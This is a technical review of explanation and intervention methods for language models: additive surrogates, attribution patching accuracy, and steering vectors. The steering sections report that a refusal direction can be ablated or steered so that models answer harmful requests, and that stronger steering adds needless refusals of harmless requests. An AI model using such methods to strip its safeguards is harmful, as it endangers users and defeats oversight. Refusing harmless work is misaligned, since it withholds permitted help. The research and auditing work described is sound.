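*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the problem to the architecture. Its proof uses texts that repeat a single word, such as "perfect", "perfect perfect" and "perfect perfect perfect". If "perfect" has a weight of w, an additive model with offset b must score these texts b + w, b + 2w and b + 3w.

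A simple transformer can't do this. Softmax makes attention a weighted average, and averaging identical vectors gives the same vector no matter how many there are. All three texts therefore produce the same output, which matches the additive model only if w is zero. Every position still has the same vector after the first layer, so the argument holds for any number of layers.

The proof leaves out positional encoding, which would let a network tell the three texts apart. Leemann and colleagues argue that real networks still can't undo softmax for all possible texts, and they tested this on unmodified models. They trained transformers on artificial texts of about 15 words whose labels followed an additive rule. When they repeated the word "perfect", the transformers' scores stayed almost constant instead of rising. Ordinary fully connected networks learned the rule well.

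The theorem applies only indirectly to LIME, because it rules out a transformer that is additive on all texts, whereas LIME needs an approximately additive fit only on shortened versions of one text. LIME also deletes all occurrences of a word together, so it never compares texts that differ only in how often they repeat a word. The measured R² values are better evidence of how much non-additivity matters in practice.

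### A surrogate with two scores per word

Leemann and colleagues propose a different surrogate, SLALOM, which copies the averaging in attention. Each token t has a value v(t) and an importance s(t), and the predicted score is

score = sum over tokens of αᵢ × v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / (sum over all tokens j of exp(s(tⱼ)))

Suppose "superb" has a value of 4 and an importance of 2, while "the" has a value of 1 and an importance of 0. Alone, "the" scores 1. Next to "superb", it gets 12% of the total weight, and the score is about 3.6. Deleting "the" would raise the score to 4. The word therefore raises the score in one context and lowers it in another, which a single number per word can't describe.

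To test SLALOM, Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from real reviews and predicted how the scores of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 would change. These edits are much smaller than the deletions in Kang and colleagues' test. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method. LIME, SHAP and several other methods performed about equally well.

Some of this advantage may come from the choice of samples. The best-performing version of SLALOM learned from texts with only a few tokens missing, like those in the test, whereas LIME normally learns from texts with any number of missing words. On a test that depends only on how a method ranks the words, SLALOM and SHAP did equally well on average. SLALOM took about 4 seconds per explanation, similar to LIME, and SHAP took about 12.

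SLALOM can't represent "not bad" either. Its prediction is a weighted average, so it lies between the lowest and highest scores of the individual words. If "not" scores 0 and "bad" scores −1, "not bad" must score between −1 and 0, however the words are weighted. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of whole phrases.

### Modeling interactions

Kang and colleagues give a similar example, "Her acting never fails to impress". Additive methods credit "never" and "fails" separately with making the sentence positive, although the effect comes from the two words together. Masking only "never" turns the score negative.

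A text of 1,000 words has about 8 trillion combinations of five words, so correcting the linear model with a term for every combination is impractical. SPEX relies on only a few combinations mattering, and predicts the score as a sum of terms, one for each of those combinations. It adds a term if the shortened text keeps an even number of the words in that combination, and subtracts it if the number is odd. For "not bad", the term for the pair adds 0.375 if the text keeps both words or neither, and subtracts 0.375 if it keeps one. These amounts are exactly the errors of the least-squares fit.

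SPEX finds the important sets using techniques from error-correcting codes, which protect messages against noise. It chooses which words to delete so that each important set leaves a recognizable pattern in the scores, and then decodes these patterns. This still takes about 20,000 runs of the model for an input of 100 words.

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. Butler and colleagues noticed that important interactions are usually hierarchical, so if a set of three words matters, the pairs within it tend to matter too. When they dropped one word from an important set in tests on sentiment analysis and image captions, the remaining set was also important over 80% of the time. ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs, fits a series of small decision trees to the scores, and extracts the interactions from the trees. Decision trees suit this structure because each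 branch adds a condition to the earlier ones. The method reproduced the models' scores about 15% to 25% more faithfully than linear surrogates did, but it works less well when interactions aren't hierarchical.

Interactions between words can explain errors that single words don't. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, now an old model, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. In 92% of cases, the model wrongly rejected the statement that one should not pull the lever. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found an interaction among those two occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

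Llama 3.2 3B made the same mistake. SPEX gave negative weights to many words in the last sentence, a warning that pulling the lever might cause physical strain. Deleting that sentence provided a check on these weights. The model's accuracy rose from 12% to 21%, even though the possible strain is another reason not to pull the lever.

It is harder to show that the interactions match the model's reasoning. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the most important group of three that SPEX found matched the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that such annotations only list relevant text and don't describe how its parts combine. It also notes that SPEX has been tested on only a handful of datasets. In addition, a ProxySPEX explanation needed about 200 terms to keep its full accuracy, far more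 than most people could take in.

### A linear map that is exact for one input

A surrogate's fit to the original input is no evidence that it predicts edits. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, provides a striking case. For any given prompt, Golden constructs a set of matrices, one per token, that reproduce the model's final vector almost exactly:

output = sum over tokens of matrixᵢ × embeddingᵢ

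The relative error was about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic. The method worked on several model families, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

Many of a transformer's nonlinear steps multiply or divide a vector by a factor that depends on the input. Normalization divides by the vector's size, attention multiplies by the attention weights, and many activation functions multiply by a gate between 0 and 1. Golden runs the model once and freezes all these factors at their values for that prompt, which makes the remaining computation linear.

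The function x × σ(x), a common activation function, shows what freezing does. At x = 2, the gate σ(x) is about 0.88, so the frozen version is 0.88 × x. The table compares it with the tangent line at x = 2, which uses the ordinary gradient:

| x | True output | Frozen map | Tangent line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.850 | 1.871 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.671 |
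| −2 | −0.238 | −1.762 | −2.602 |

The frozen map is exact at 2, but its slope there is 0.88 instead of 1.09, so it underestimates the change by about a fifth even for a tiny step. The tangent line has the correct slope, so its prediction at 2.1 is accurate. Despite the paper's title, Golden's map is not locally linear in the sense of predicting the outputs for nearby inputs.

Exact reproduction is also easy, because for any nonzero input and any output, some matrix maps that input to that output. Golden's matrices are more informative than arbitrary ones because they come from the model's own operations. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their main directions corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden".

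Golden acknowledges that the matrices change greatly a short distance from the input, but considers this less important for language models because text can reach only separate points in the embedding space. The gaps between these points make the problem worse for predicting the effects of edits, because replacing a token moves its embedding all the way to another point. This changes the attention weights and gates that the map holds fixed, so the matrices must be recomputed for the edited prompt.

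## Attribution patching and the error of the gradient

Linear surrogates assume that the effects of words add up, and attribution patching makes a similar assumption about the network's internal components. It uses a gradient to estimate how much each component, such as an attention head or neuron, contributes to an answer. Researchers can check these estimates against direct measurements, so they know a good deal about the errors.

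### Measuring an effect and estimating it

The direct measurement is activation patching, which needs two prompts that differ in a controlled way. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary". The second prompt swaps the names. A researcher runs the first prompt again, replaces one component's activation with its value from the second prompt, and lets the later layers recompute. The researcher then records the change in a score M, such as the log probability of "Mary". If the component's activation is a in the first prompt and a + δ in the second, then

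true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Every component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run of each prompt and one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients:

estimated effect = (gradient of M at a) · δ

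This is the first-order Taylor prediction, so the gap between the two quantities equals the remainder that the linear approximation omits. Because the step δ comes from a real token swap, the gap measures how well a gradient predicts the effect of a realistic change, which tests with random noise can't measure. Each measurement covers only one component, while the rest of the network still processes the first prompt.

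### Early failures

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the two methods on the connections inside a small model that completes Python documentation. The two sets of scores were weakly correlated, with an R² of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, and they infer from this that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are. But the slope of a fitted line equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is √0.27, or 0.52, so the two sets of scores had almost the same spread. The low slope mostly reflects the weak correlation and doesn't show a general overestimate.

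Syed and colleagues confirmed an overestimate for a few outliers. They moved the activation gradually from one value to the other and found that the score changed quickly at first and then leveled off. The rankings were still useful. On two of three tasks, they were better than a much slower method based on activation patching at recovering the components that earlier researchers had identified.

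Kramár and colleagues studied models with up to 12 billion parameters and found two reasons why the gradient misses important components. One is saturated attention. When an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, softmax is nearly flat, so the gradient is close to zero. But a patch can still move the attention score into the range where softmax is steeper and change the weight a lot. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the layers that follow.

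The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a patch raises the score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the reduction by 10%, the estimate is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient at one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. They call the method with both remedies AtP\*.

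### Splitting the error

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error into two parts:

true effect − estimated effect = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M at a. The term δᵀHδ measures how quickly the slope changes in the direction of the patch. The remainder is at most L|δ|³/6, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian along the path from a to a + δ.

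The full Hessian would be very large, but the formula uses only its product with δ. Zhang and Wang obtain this Hessian-vector product by multiplying the gradient by δ and differentiating the result. Adding ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate takes about three times as long as attribution patching alone.

Earlier corrections dealt with nonlinear steps close to the patched component. Zhang and Wang show that this isn't enough, because most of the error arises in the later layers. They compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole computation from that neuron to the output. The two differed by factors of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, far larger than with no correction.

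The same term gives a warning sign, which Zhang and Wang call the reliability score:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimated effect|)

Despite the name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. At a score of 1, the curvature term is as large as the estimate and could double it or cancel it. In a test on 3,600 estimates from Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates, including 89% of those with an error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had an error that large. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates, and about 3% of the unflagged ones, had an error above 50%.

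A single correction fits a parabola at the starting point, which can overshoot if the step is long. The multi-step version divides the path into K equal steps, recomputes the gradient and curvature at each, and adds up the predicted changes. The upper bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

When the input to a sigmoid rises from −6 to 2, the output rises by 0.88. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.02, a single correction predicts 0.10, and five steps predict 0.92. When the input rises from 0 to 8, the gradient predicts four times the true change, but the reliability score is zero because the curvature at the starting point is zero.

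### Results across models

For the five attention heads with the largest true effects, Zhang and Wang measured the error as a percentage of the range of true effects. For name-swap prompts, the second prompt exchanges the two names. For factual prompts, the second prompt has a random token at position 3 in place of the original.

| Model and prompts | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
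|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name swap | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, name swap | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, name swap | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia 410M, name swap | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, factual | 41.57% | 35.79% | 32.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |
| Pythia 410M, factual | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |

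On most name-swap prompts, five steps removed about 80% of the error. The exception is Pythia 410M, where the patch was so large that a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. Five steps brought the error only slightly below its original level.

One attention head in GPT-2 shows how such errors affect a ranking. The head detects repeated tokens, which helps the model predict the correct name. Its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but the gradient estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th. One correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so the check would have flagged it. But the correction recovered only about 39% of the missing effect, so the remainder was larger than the curvature term.

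### Where curvature corrections stop helping

On factual prompts, the corrections barely reduced the error. The random tokens can't fully explain this. A third task, in which the model has to predict a year later than a given one, also replaced the token at position 3 with a random one, and five steps cut Llama's error there from 19.51% to 6.51%. Corrections can also work on factual recall. When Zhang and Wang replaced "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum" and made similar swaps in other prompts, one correction reduced the average error over all heads by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia 410M. The corrections may have helped so little on the factual prompts with random tokens because a random token often destroys the name of the subject, which the answer depends on, while in the year task it replaces a less important word.

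A comparison with integrated gradients suggests that extra curvature terms won't solve the problem. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over many points between a and a + δ. With enough points, it must give the true effect, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change. The multi-step correction must also converge on the true effect. On factual prompts, the two methods' average errors differed by at most half a percentage point, but both remained far from the measured effects. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, for example, integrated gradients had an error of 31.95% with ten points.

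This could happen if the score jumps within a stretch too narrow for either method to sample, as at the edge of an activation plateau. It could also happen if the experiment's measured effects and the corrections don't describe exactly the same change. Pythia's name-swap results make the second explanation worth checking. Raising the number of points from 10 to 35 increased the error of integrated gradients from 17.26% to 18.47%. Zhang and Wang say the multi-step error on these prompts falls at the predicted rate of 1/K², but it levels off at about 17% to 18% instead of approaching zero. Measuring the score at several hundred points along the path for a few heads would show which explanation is right.

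### Changing the gradient

An altered gradient can predict the effects of large changes better than the true one. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) treat attention weights, normalization factors and gates as constants during the backward pass, much as Golden does to build an exact linear map for one prompt. For the MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, estimates from the ordinary gradient had a correlation of 0.006 with activation patching results, compared with 0.956 for estimates from the altered gradient.

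The frozen slope is wrong for tiny steps, but it can be closer to the average slope over a whole patch than the true slope is. The test used 100 pairs of name-swap prompts. A high correlation shows that the estimates rise and fall with the true effects, but the estimates could still all be too large or too small.

### Learning the error from exact measurements

Zhang and Wang recommend correcting only the components that the reliability score flags. Later timings by two of the same researchers, in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), suggest that measuring those components exactly is usually better. On Gemma 2 9B, applying one correction to each of 256 neurons took about 19 seconds per layer, while a run with 256 exact measurements took 1.3 to 2.7 seconds. Four-step corrections of the same neurons took about 132 seconds, longer than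 measuring all 14,336 neurons in the layer exactly.

Computing the curvature for all components at once is faster, but the result includes interactions between components. In Qwen3 8B, the combined size of a head's interactions with the other 1,151 heads was typically 77 times the head's own curvature.

Zhang and colleagues instead use exact measurements to improve the estimates for components they didn't measure. On a single prompt, many of the gradient's errors have the same sign. They spend 64 of the 256 measurements on a random sample drawn from all parts of the ranking and the other 192 on the largest estimates. For every unmeasured component, they compute

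corrected estimate = gradient estimate + median error in the sample

This lowered Gemma's average error by 17% on name-swap prompts, 26% on factual prompts and 20% on grammar prompts, compared with spending the same time measuring only the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. Calculating the median from the components with the largest estimates instead raised the error in eight of nine settings. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the improvement is in the many small effects and hardly changes the top of the ranking.

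Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so averaging over more prompts doesn't remove them. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, calculated each measured head's average error, and added it to that head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual prompts, this reduced the error in the average effects by 75% in one model and 79% in another. A version that used curvature instead of exact measurements reduced it by only 46%. The curvature estimates were noisy, but the difference also suggests that much of the error on factual prompts arises away from the starting point, where the curvature at that point gives no information.

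The learned correction can also increase the error, as it did by 52% on name prompts with Qwen2.5 7B. This was probably because the method measured each head mainly on prompts where the estimate for that head was large, and the errors on those prompts weren't typical. The method saved more compute than its initial measurements used only after about 500 to 2,700 prompts.

### Using a ranking in an audit

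Suppose an auditor finds a prompt on which a model behaves harmfully and wants to know which components cause the behavior. The auditor ranks the components by attribution patching, then measures the exact effects of the top 20. As Kramár and colleagues point out, this catches components whose effects the gradient overestimates, but not those whose effects it underestimates. The GPT-2 head in 27th place would not be measured, although its true effect is the seventh largest.

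For attention heads, the auditor can avoid the problem by measuring all of them. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024, so a complete test takes about a thousand runs per prompt. Measuring every neuron in all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B would take roughly 40 to 90 minutes per prompt, based on Zhang and colleagues' timings, which is feasible for a few prompts but not for thousands. Kramár and colleagues offer a check that requires less compute. They patch random groups of the components left off the shortlist and calculate a statistical upper limit on the largest effect they could have missed. The limit assumes that effects within a group roughly add up.

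The sign of an estimate can also be wrong. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a study of the components behind refusals, warns that a component with a positive estimate may have a negative true effect. An auditor who trusted the estimate could disable a component that suppresses the harmful behavior. The study limits this risk by using exact activation patching to find the five most important layers, and attribution patching only within them.

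Exact measurements of single components can also miss important components when these are redundant. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) analyzes attention to several positions that carry nearly the same information. Lowering the attention to one of them shifts it to the others, so the output hardly changes and the gradient is close to zero. The gradient is right about the single patch here, and activation patching would also find almost no effect, even if the positions matter greatly as a group. Both methods could therefore miss a harmful mechanism with several redundant parts.

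Finding such groups requires patching many components together. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a score for every component so that the model keeps its behavior when they patch everything except the k highest-scoring components. They draw a new k at each training step, so the ranking has to work for groups of every size. On a public benchmark for locating such mechanisms, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95. The benchmark's tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and name prompts, so the result doesn't show how well the method finds a mechanism that someone has tried to hide.

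All of these methods also need a prompt that triggers the behavior. Without one, a hidden mechanism may be on a plateau where its gradient is close to zero, and even exact patching between two harmless prompts may never activate it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models with implanted hidden behaviors, and the most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts.

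## Steering vectors at different strengths

Attribution patching estimates which components of a network cause a behavior. Steering changes the behavior directly by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations as it generates text. A developer might use it to make a model refuse more harmful requests, and an attacker might use it to make the model refuse fewer. Because the vector is the same for every prompt, steering relies on three assumptions:

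- The concept, such as refusal, has a single direction in activation space.
- That direction has the intended effect on every prompt.
- The effect grows in proportion to the vector's strength.

These assumptions can fail separately. A vector could point the right way for every prompt and still need a different strength for each.

### From pairs of prompts to a vector

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses a common recipe. One of the test questions offers a choice between 100 dollars after a week (A) and 10 dollars right now (B). To compute a vector for impatience, one takes these steps:

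1. Run the model on the question followed by the impatient answer, B. Save the residual stream's vector at the answer letter, in one chosen layer.
2. Do the same with the patient answer, A, and subtract this vector from the one for B.
3. Repeat this for 250 questions about the same behavior and average the differences.

The average is the steering vector s. To steer the model, one replaces the activation a in that layer with

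a + λ × s

at every step of generation. The strength λ is positive to encourage the behavior and negative to discourage it. At λ = 1, the shift moves the average activation for patient answers exactly onto the average for impatient ones.

To make a refusal vector, researchers usually subtract the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. The best layer and token position differ between models. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), the most effective refusal vectors came from layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 of Qwen 3 8B, each at a different token position. Some researchers rescale the vector to length 1, so a strength of 10 can be a much larger change in one study than in another.

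### Different vectors for the same behavior

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 refusal vectors from different kinds of request. Some requests involved crime or hate speech, while others lacked necessary information or asked for something the model can't do. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2 9B, vectors from two samples of the same kind of request had a similarity above 0.95. The similarity between vectors from different kinds was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but it was only 0.13 between the vectors for missing information and general safety.

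Refusal therefore has no single direction, but adding any of the 11 vectors made the model refuse more. The vectors mainly changed how the refusals sounded. One made the model stress that it isn't human, and another produced short expressions of confusion.

Local linearity can explain why such different vectors have similar effects. The effect of a small shift depends only on its component along the gradient, so two perpendicular vectors of equal length have the same effect if each lies 45° from the gradient. Similar effects are therefore only weak evidence that all refusals share one mechanism.

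Removing a direction tests whether refusals depend on it. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety refusals, Gemma stopped refusing requests about crime and hate speech. It still refused 34% to 45% of the requests that lacked information, had no definite answer, exceeded its abilities or treated it as a person. The choice of examples also mattered a lot. In another test, removing any one of the 11 vectors eliminated no more than 15% of Gemma's refusals.

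### Prompts that move the wrong way

Braun tested one steering vector for each of 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat, now an old model. Braun measured the logit of the answer that shows the behavior minus the logit of the other answer. Steering raised this difference on average, but lowered it for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviors, and 50% is what one would expect from a vector with no consistent effect. These figures include even tiny decreases, so the model may have given the same answer to many of these questions with and without steering.

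The vectors worked better for behaviors whose individual differences pointed in similar directions. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, which makes their average, the steering vector, shorter. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviors and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all differences have the same length, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector is the inverse of this ratio, so about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviors and below 0.25 for the least. Random directions would give about 0.05, so even the worst vectors captured something that the pairs had in common.

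Some of the disagreement may come from the answer letters rather than the behavior. If the impatient answer is A in half of the pairs and B in the other half, the contrast between the letters has opposite signs in the two halves, so it cancels out of the average but lowers the individual similarities.

Agreement can also rise without making the vector more reliable. Braun added instructions that encouraged the behavior to one prompt in each pair and instructions that discouraged it to the other. The differences then agreed more closely, probably because every pair contained the same contrast between instructions. Across all seven prompt designs, steering still had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of questions. Agreement helps predict which behaviors can be steered, but Braun acknowledges that this correlation doesn't establish a cause.

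Steering was also more reliable when the two sets of activations were better separated along the steering vector. Braun measured this separation with d′, the distance between the two averages divided by the spread. For the least steerable behaviors, the two sets overlapped along the steering vector, although another direction separated them completely. This doesn't show that a better steering direction exists, because the test used only 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions each, and some direction will almost always separate that few points perfectly, even if their labels are random.

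*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found no such relationship across 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, where the correlation between separation and success was −0.045. That sample is large enough to rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one. Bas and Novak also measured separation differently from Braun, using the raw gap between positive and negative examples, which ignores how much the examples vary. They scored success by how strongly the steered answers showed a trait, whereas Braun measured how much steering changed the answers. A model that is already agreeable would therefore score well on agreeableness in Bas and Novak's study even if the vector did nothing.

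### Where in the network steering works

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) offers a test that requires no training. A model's final step turns its last hidden state into token scores. The test applies that step to the hidden state of an earlier layer, a method called the logit lens, and records how often the correct answer already has the highest score.

Billa applied the logit lens to 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, in five models. The highest accuracy across layers correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. In Llama 8B, for example, steering raised the probability of the target continent by 77 percentage points. Concepts based on whether a number is odd or even had an accuracy below 5%, and steering typically changed their probabilities by less than one percentage point.

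The test also helps choose a layer. In Gemma 2 2B, logit-lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering a prompt about London toward "Paris" worked in a late layer but had no effect in the middle layer, where researchers often steer by default. Earlier layers can still contain information that the logit lens misses. A small trained network could complete sequences such as days of the week from layer 5, with 91% accuracy. Billa suggests that nonlinear methods might work in such layers, but that no method can work where even the trained network fails.

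Billa explains the correlation by treating the final step C as approximately linear:

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

Here h is the hidden state and d is the steering vector. If C(d) gives the target token a high score, adding d raises that token's score. The formula leaves out all layers between the steered layer and the output, so it should work best near the end of the network, where Billa's successful interventions were.

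The prediction covers only single-token answers and needs carefully matched tasks. Across tasks with different formats and numbers of answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and could have been due to chance. Refusal steering often works in middle layers, but Billa's test of refusal measured how well the activations separate there, not logit-lens accuracy.

### Undershooting and overshooting

A vector with the right direction can still fail if its strength is wrong. Suppose a single number describes an activation's position along the refusal direction. The model answers when the number is below 5, refuses when it is between 5 and 10, and produces broken text above 10. The table shows where three prompts end up:

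| Starting position | Strength 4 | Strength 6 | Strength 9 | Strength that reaches 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1, answers | 3, answers | 6, refuses | 10.5 |
| 0 | 4, answers | 6, refuses | 9, refuses | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7, refuses | 9, refuses | 12, broken text | 4.5 |

The prompt at −3 reaches the refusal region only at a strength of 8 or more, while the prompt at 3 overshoots it at any strength above 7, so no single strength works for all three prompts.

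As steering strength increases, the model switches abruptly from complying to refusing on each prompt, but averaging over many prompts hides this. If the strengths at which it switches follow a bell curve, the share of refusals rises along an S-shaped curve. Extrapolating from the flat start of that curve underestimates the effect of stronger steering, and extrapolating from the steep middle overestimates it.

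### How behavior changes with strength

Joad and colleagues tested their refusal vectors on 100 requests that Gemma 2 9B should refuse and 100 harmless ones. In each cell, the first figure is the share of refusals among requests it should refuse, and the second is the share among harmless ones:

| Vector computed from | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
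| General safety | 95% / 25% | 97% / 59% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
| Professional advice | 94% / 29% | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 95% / 24% | 95% / 38% | 100% / 66% | 100% / 97% |
| Missing information | 94% / 20% | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% | 98% / 88% |

Beyond a strength of 10, steering mostly adds needless refusals, much as lowering a refusal threshold would. They increase unevenly with strength. With the general safety vector, they rise by 40 percentage points between strengths 30 and 60, but by only one point between 60 and 100.

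The researchers conclude that all the vectors act like a single control with nearly the same trade-off. Their main comparison uses a strength of 100, at which the model refuses nearly every request, so the vectors can hardly differ. At a strength of 30, needless refusals range from 38% to 82% across the vectors, which clearly differ in potency. The unsteered model isn't a reliable baseline for this table. The researchers selected requests so that it would refuse half of each group, but needless refusals fall to 25% with a refusal vector, which shouldn't reduce them.

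In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tried every whole-number steering strength on each prompt, up to 12 to make a model answer harmful requests and up to 8 to make it refuse harmless ones. They counted a prompt as flipped if at least one strength produced the target behavior in intelligible text. In Tülu 3 8B, their best vector flipped about 99% of prompts and their worst 73%.

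These figures show that a single direction can flip almost every prompt, but they are best cases because the strength may differ from prompt to prompt. Any one strength could flip a much smaller share. The examples used to build the vector also mattered. A vector built from one outside dataset flipped 98% of prompts, a larger share than vectors from two of the three safety training datasets, although Bodin and colleagues argue that the model's own safety training data work best.

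Increasing a steering vector's strength can eventually weaken the trait it is meant to produce. In Bas and Novak's tests, the target trait grew stronger at first, peaked, and then weakened as strength increased, while coherence fell throughout. Some formatting habits were an exception and benefited from stronger steering.

### A strength tested in chat may not suit an agent

Developers usually choose a strength on single questions, but the model may later run as an agent that calls tools over many steps. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured refusal steering in both settings. Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve to each set of results and compared the midpoints, which are the strengths that produce half of the full effect:

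| Model and goal | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, more refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, more refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, more refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B, more refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 |

In Pinto's results, the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect changed with steering strength, so the effect did not grow in proportion to strength in both settings. When the goal was more refusal, Qwen2.5 7B's ratio fell from 10 at one strength to 0.84 at another, and Llama's rose from 0.07 to 1.1. A researcher who tested only one strength could therefore conclude that agents are more sensitive to steering, or less, depending on the strength chosen.

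The exact shape of the curve is less certain, because another formula fitted better in four of the five cases Pinto analyzed in detail. The direction of the shift rarely depended on the formula, however. The chat prompt also contained an instruction to comply that the agent prompt lacked. That could make refusal harder to induce in chat, but it can't explain why suppressing refusals in Qwen2.5 7B also took less strength in the agent than in chat.

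Steering too strongly can distort the fitted curve. In OLMo 2 7B, the agent's response was nearly complete at a strength of 30 but fell to about zero at 43, after the output had stopped being coherent. The fitted curve put the agent's midpoint 20 units above chat's, whereas reading off where each response reached one half put it 3.6 units below. Pinto excluded this case from the main conclusions.

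### Moving between basins

Finlayson and colleagues found basins in activation space, regions where later layers respond only weakly to small changes. They propose that a steering vector changes behavior by moving an activation from one basin to another. A weak shift would leave the activation in its original basin, and a strong one could move it past the target basin.

Experiments on Llama 3 8B Instruct found two basins along the refusal direction at many token positions, one containing the activations of a normal answer and the other those of a refusal. When the model was asked why the sky is blue, steering only the first token position of its reply into the refusal basin made it refuse. The activations at later, unsteered positions also tended to lie in the refusal basin.

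This shows that changing one position can be enough, although it took more strength than steering every position usually takes. It is weaker evidence that the basins themselves sustain a refusal. The later activations may lie in the refusal basin only because the reply began as a refusal and continued as one.

The researchers tested the idea on a larger scale by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. Their vector was the difference between the average activations on Chinese and English Wikipedia pages. For each token, they searched along this direction for another basin and chose the strength that put the activation at its lowest point. They compared this adaptive method with fixed strengths on 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The table shows how often the most likely next token was still clearly not Chinese:

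| How the strength was chosen | Wikipedia | Other web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned difference of averages | 17.16% | 18.74% |
| Best fixed strength on 1,000 other Wikipedia tokens | 11.18% | 8.18% |
| Adaptive, using basins | 10.55% | 6.61% |
| Best strength for each token, chosen with hindsight | 4.43% | 3.92% |

On other web pages, the same direction fails 3.92% of the time if each token gets its best strength, so more than half of the failures at the tuned fixed strength come from the choice of strength rather than the direction. The adaptive method closes about 37% of the gap between the fixed and best strengths on other web pages and 9% on Wikipedia. Most of the failures that remain at the best strength involve unfinished words, which the model completes in English at any strength.

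The improvement supports the basin account, but tuning a single fixed strength helped much more than adapting it afterward. The score also measures only the script of the next token, so a meaningless Chinese character counts as a success.

### Why steered text stays coherent, and when it stops

A steering vector usually moves activations to points that no text produces, which could make the output nonsense. If later layers correct such errors, as Finlayson and colleagues argue, the vector only has to move activations into the right basin. This would explain why a crude average often works as a steering vector. It would also explain why weak steering may do nothing, since the same correction cancels small shifts.

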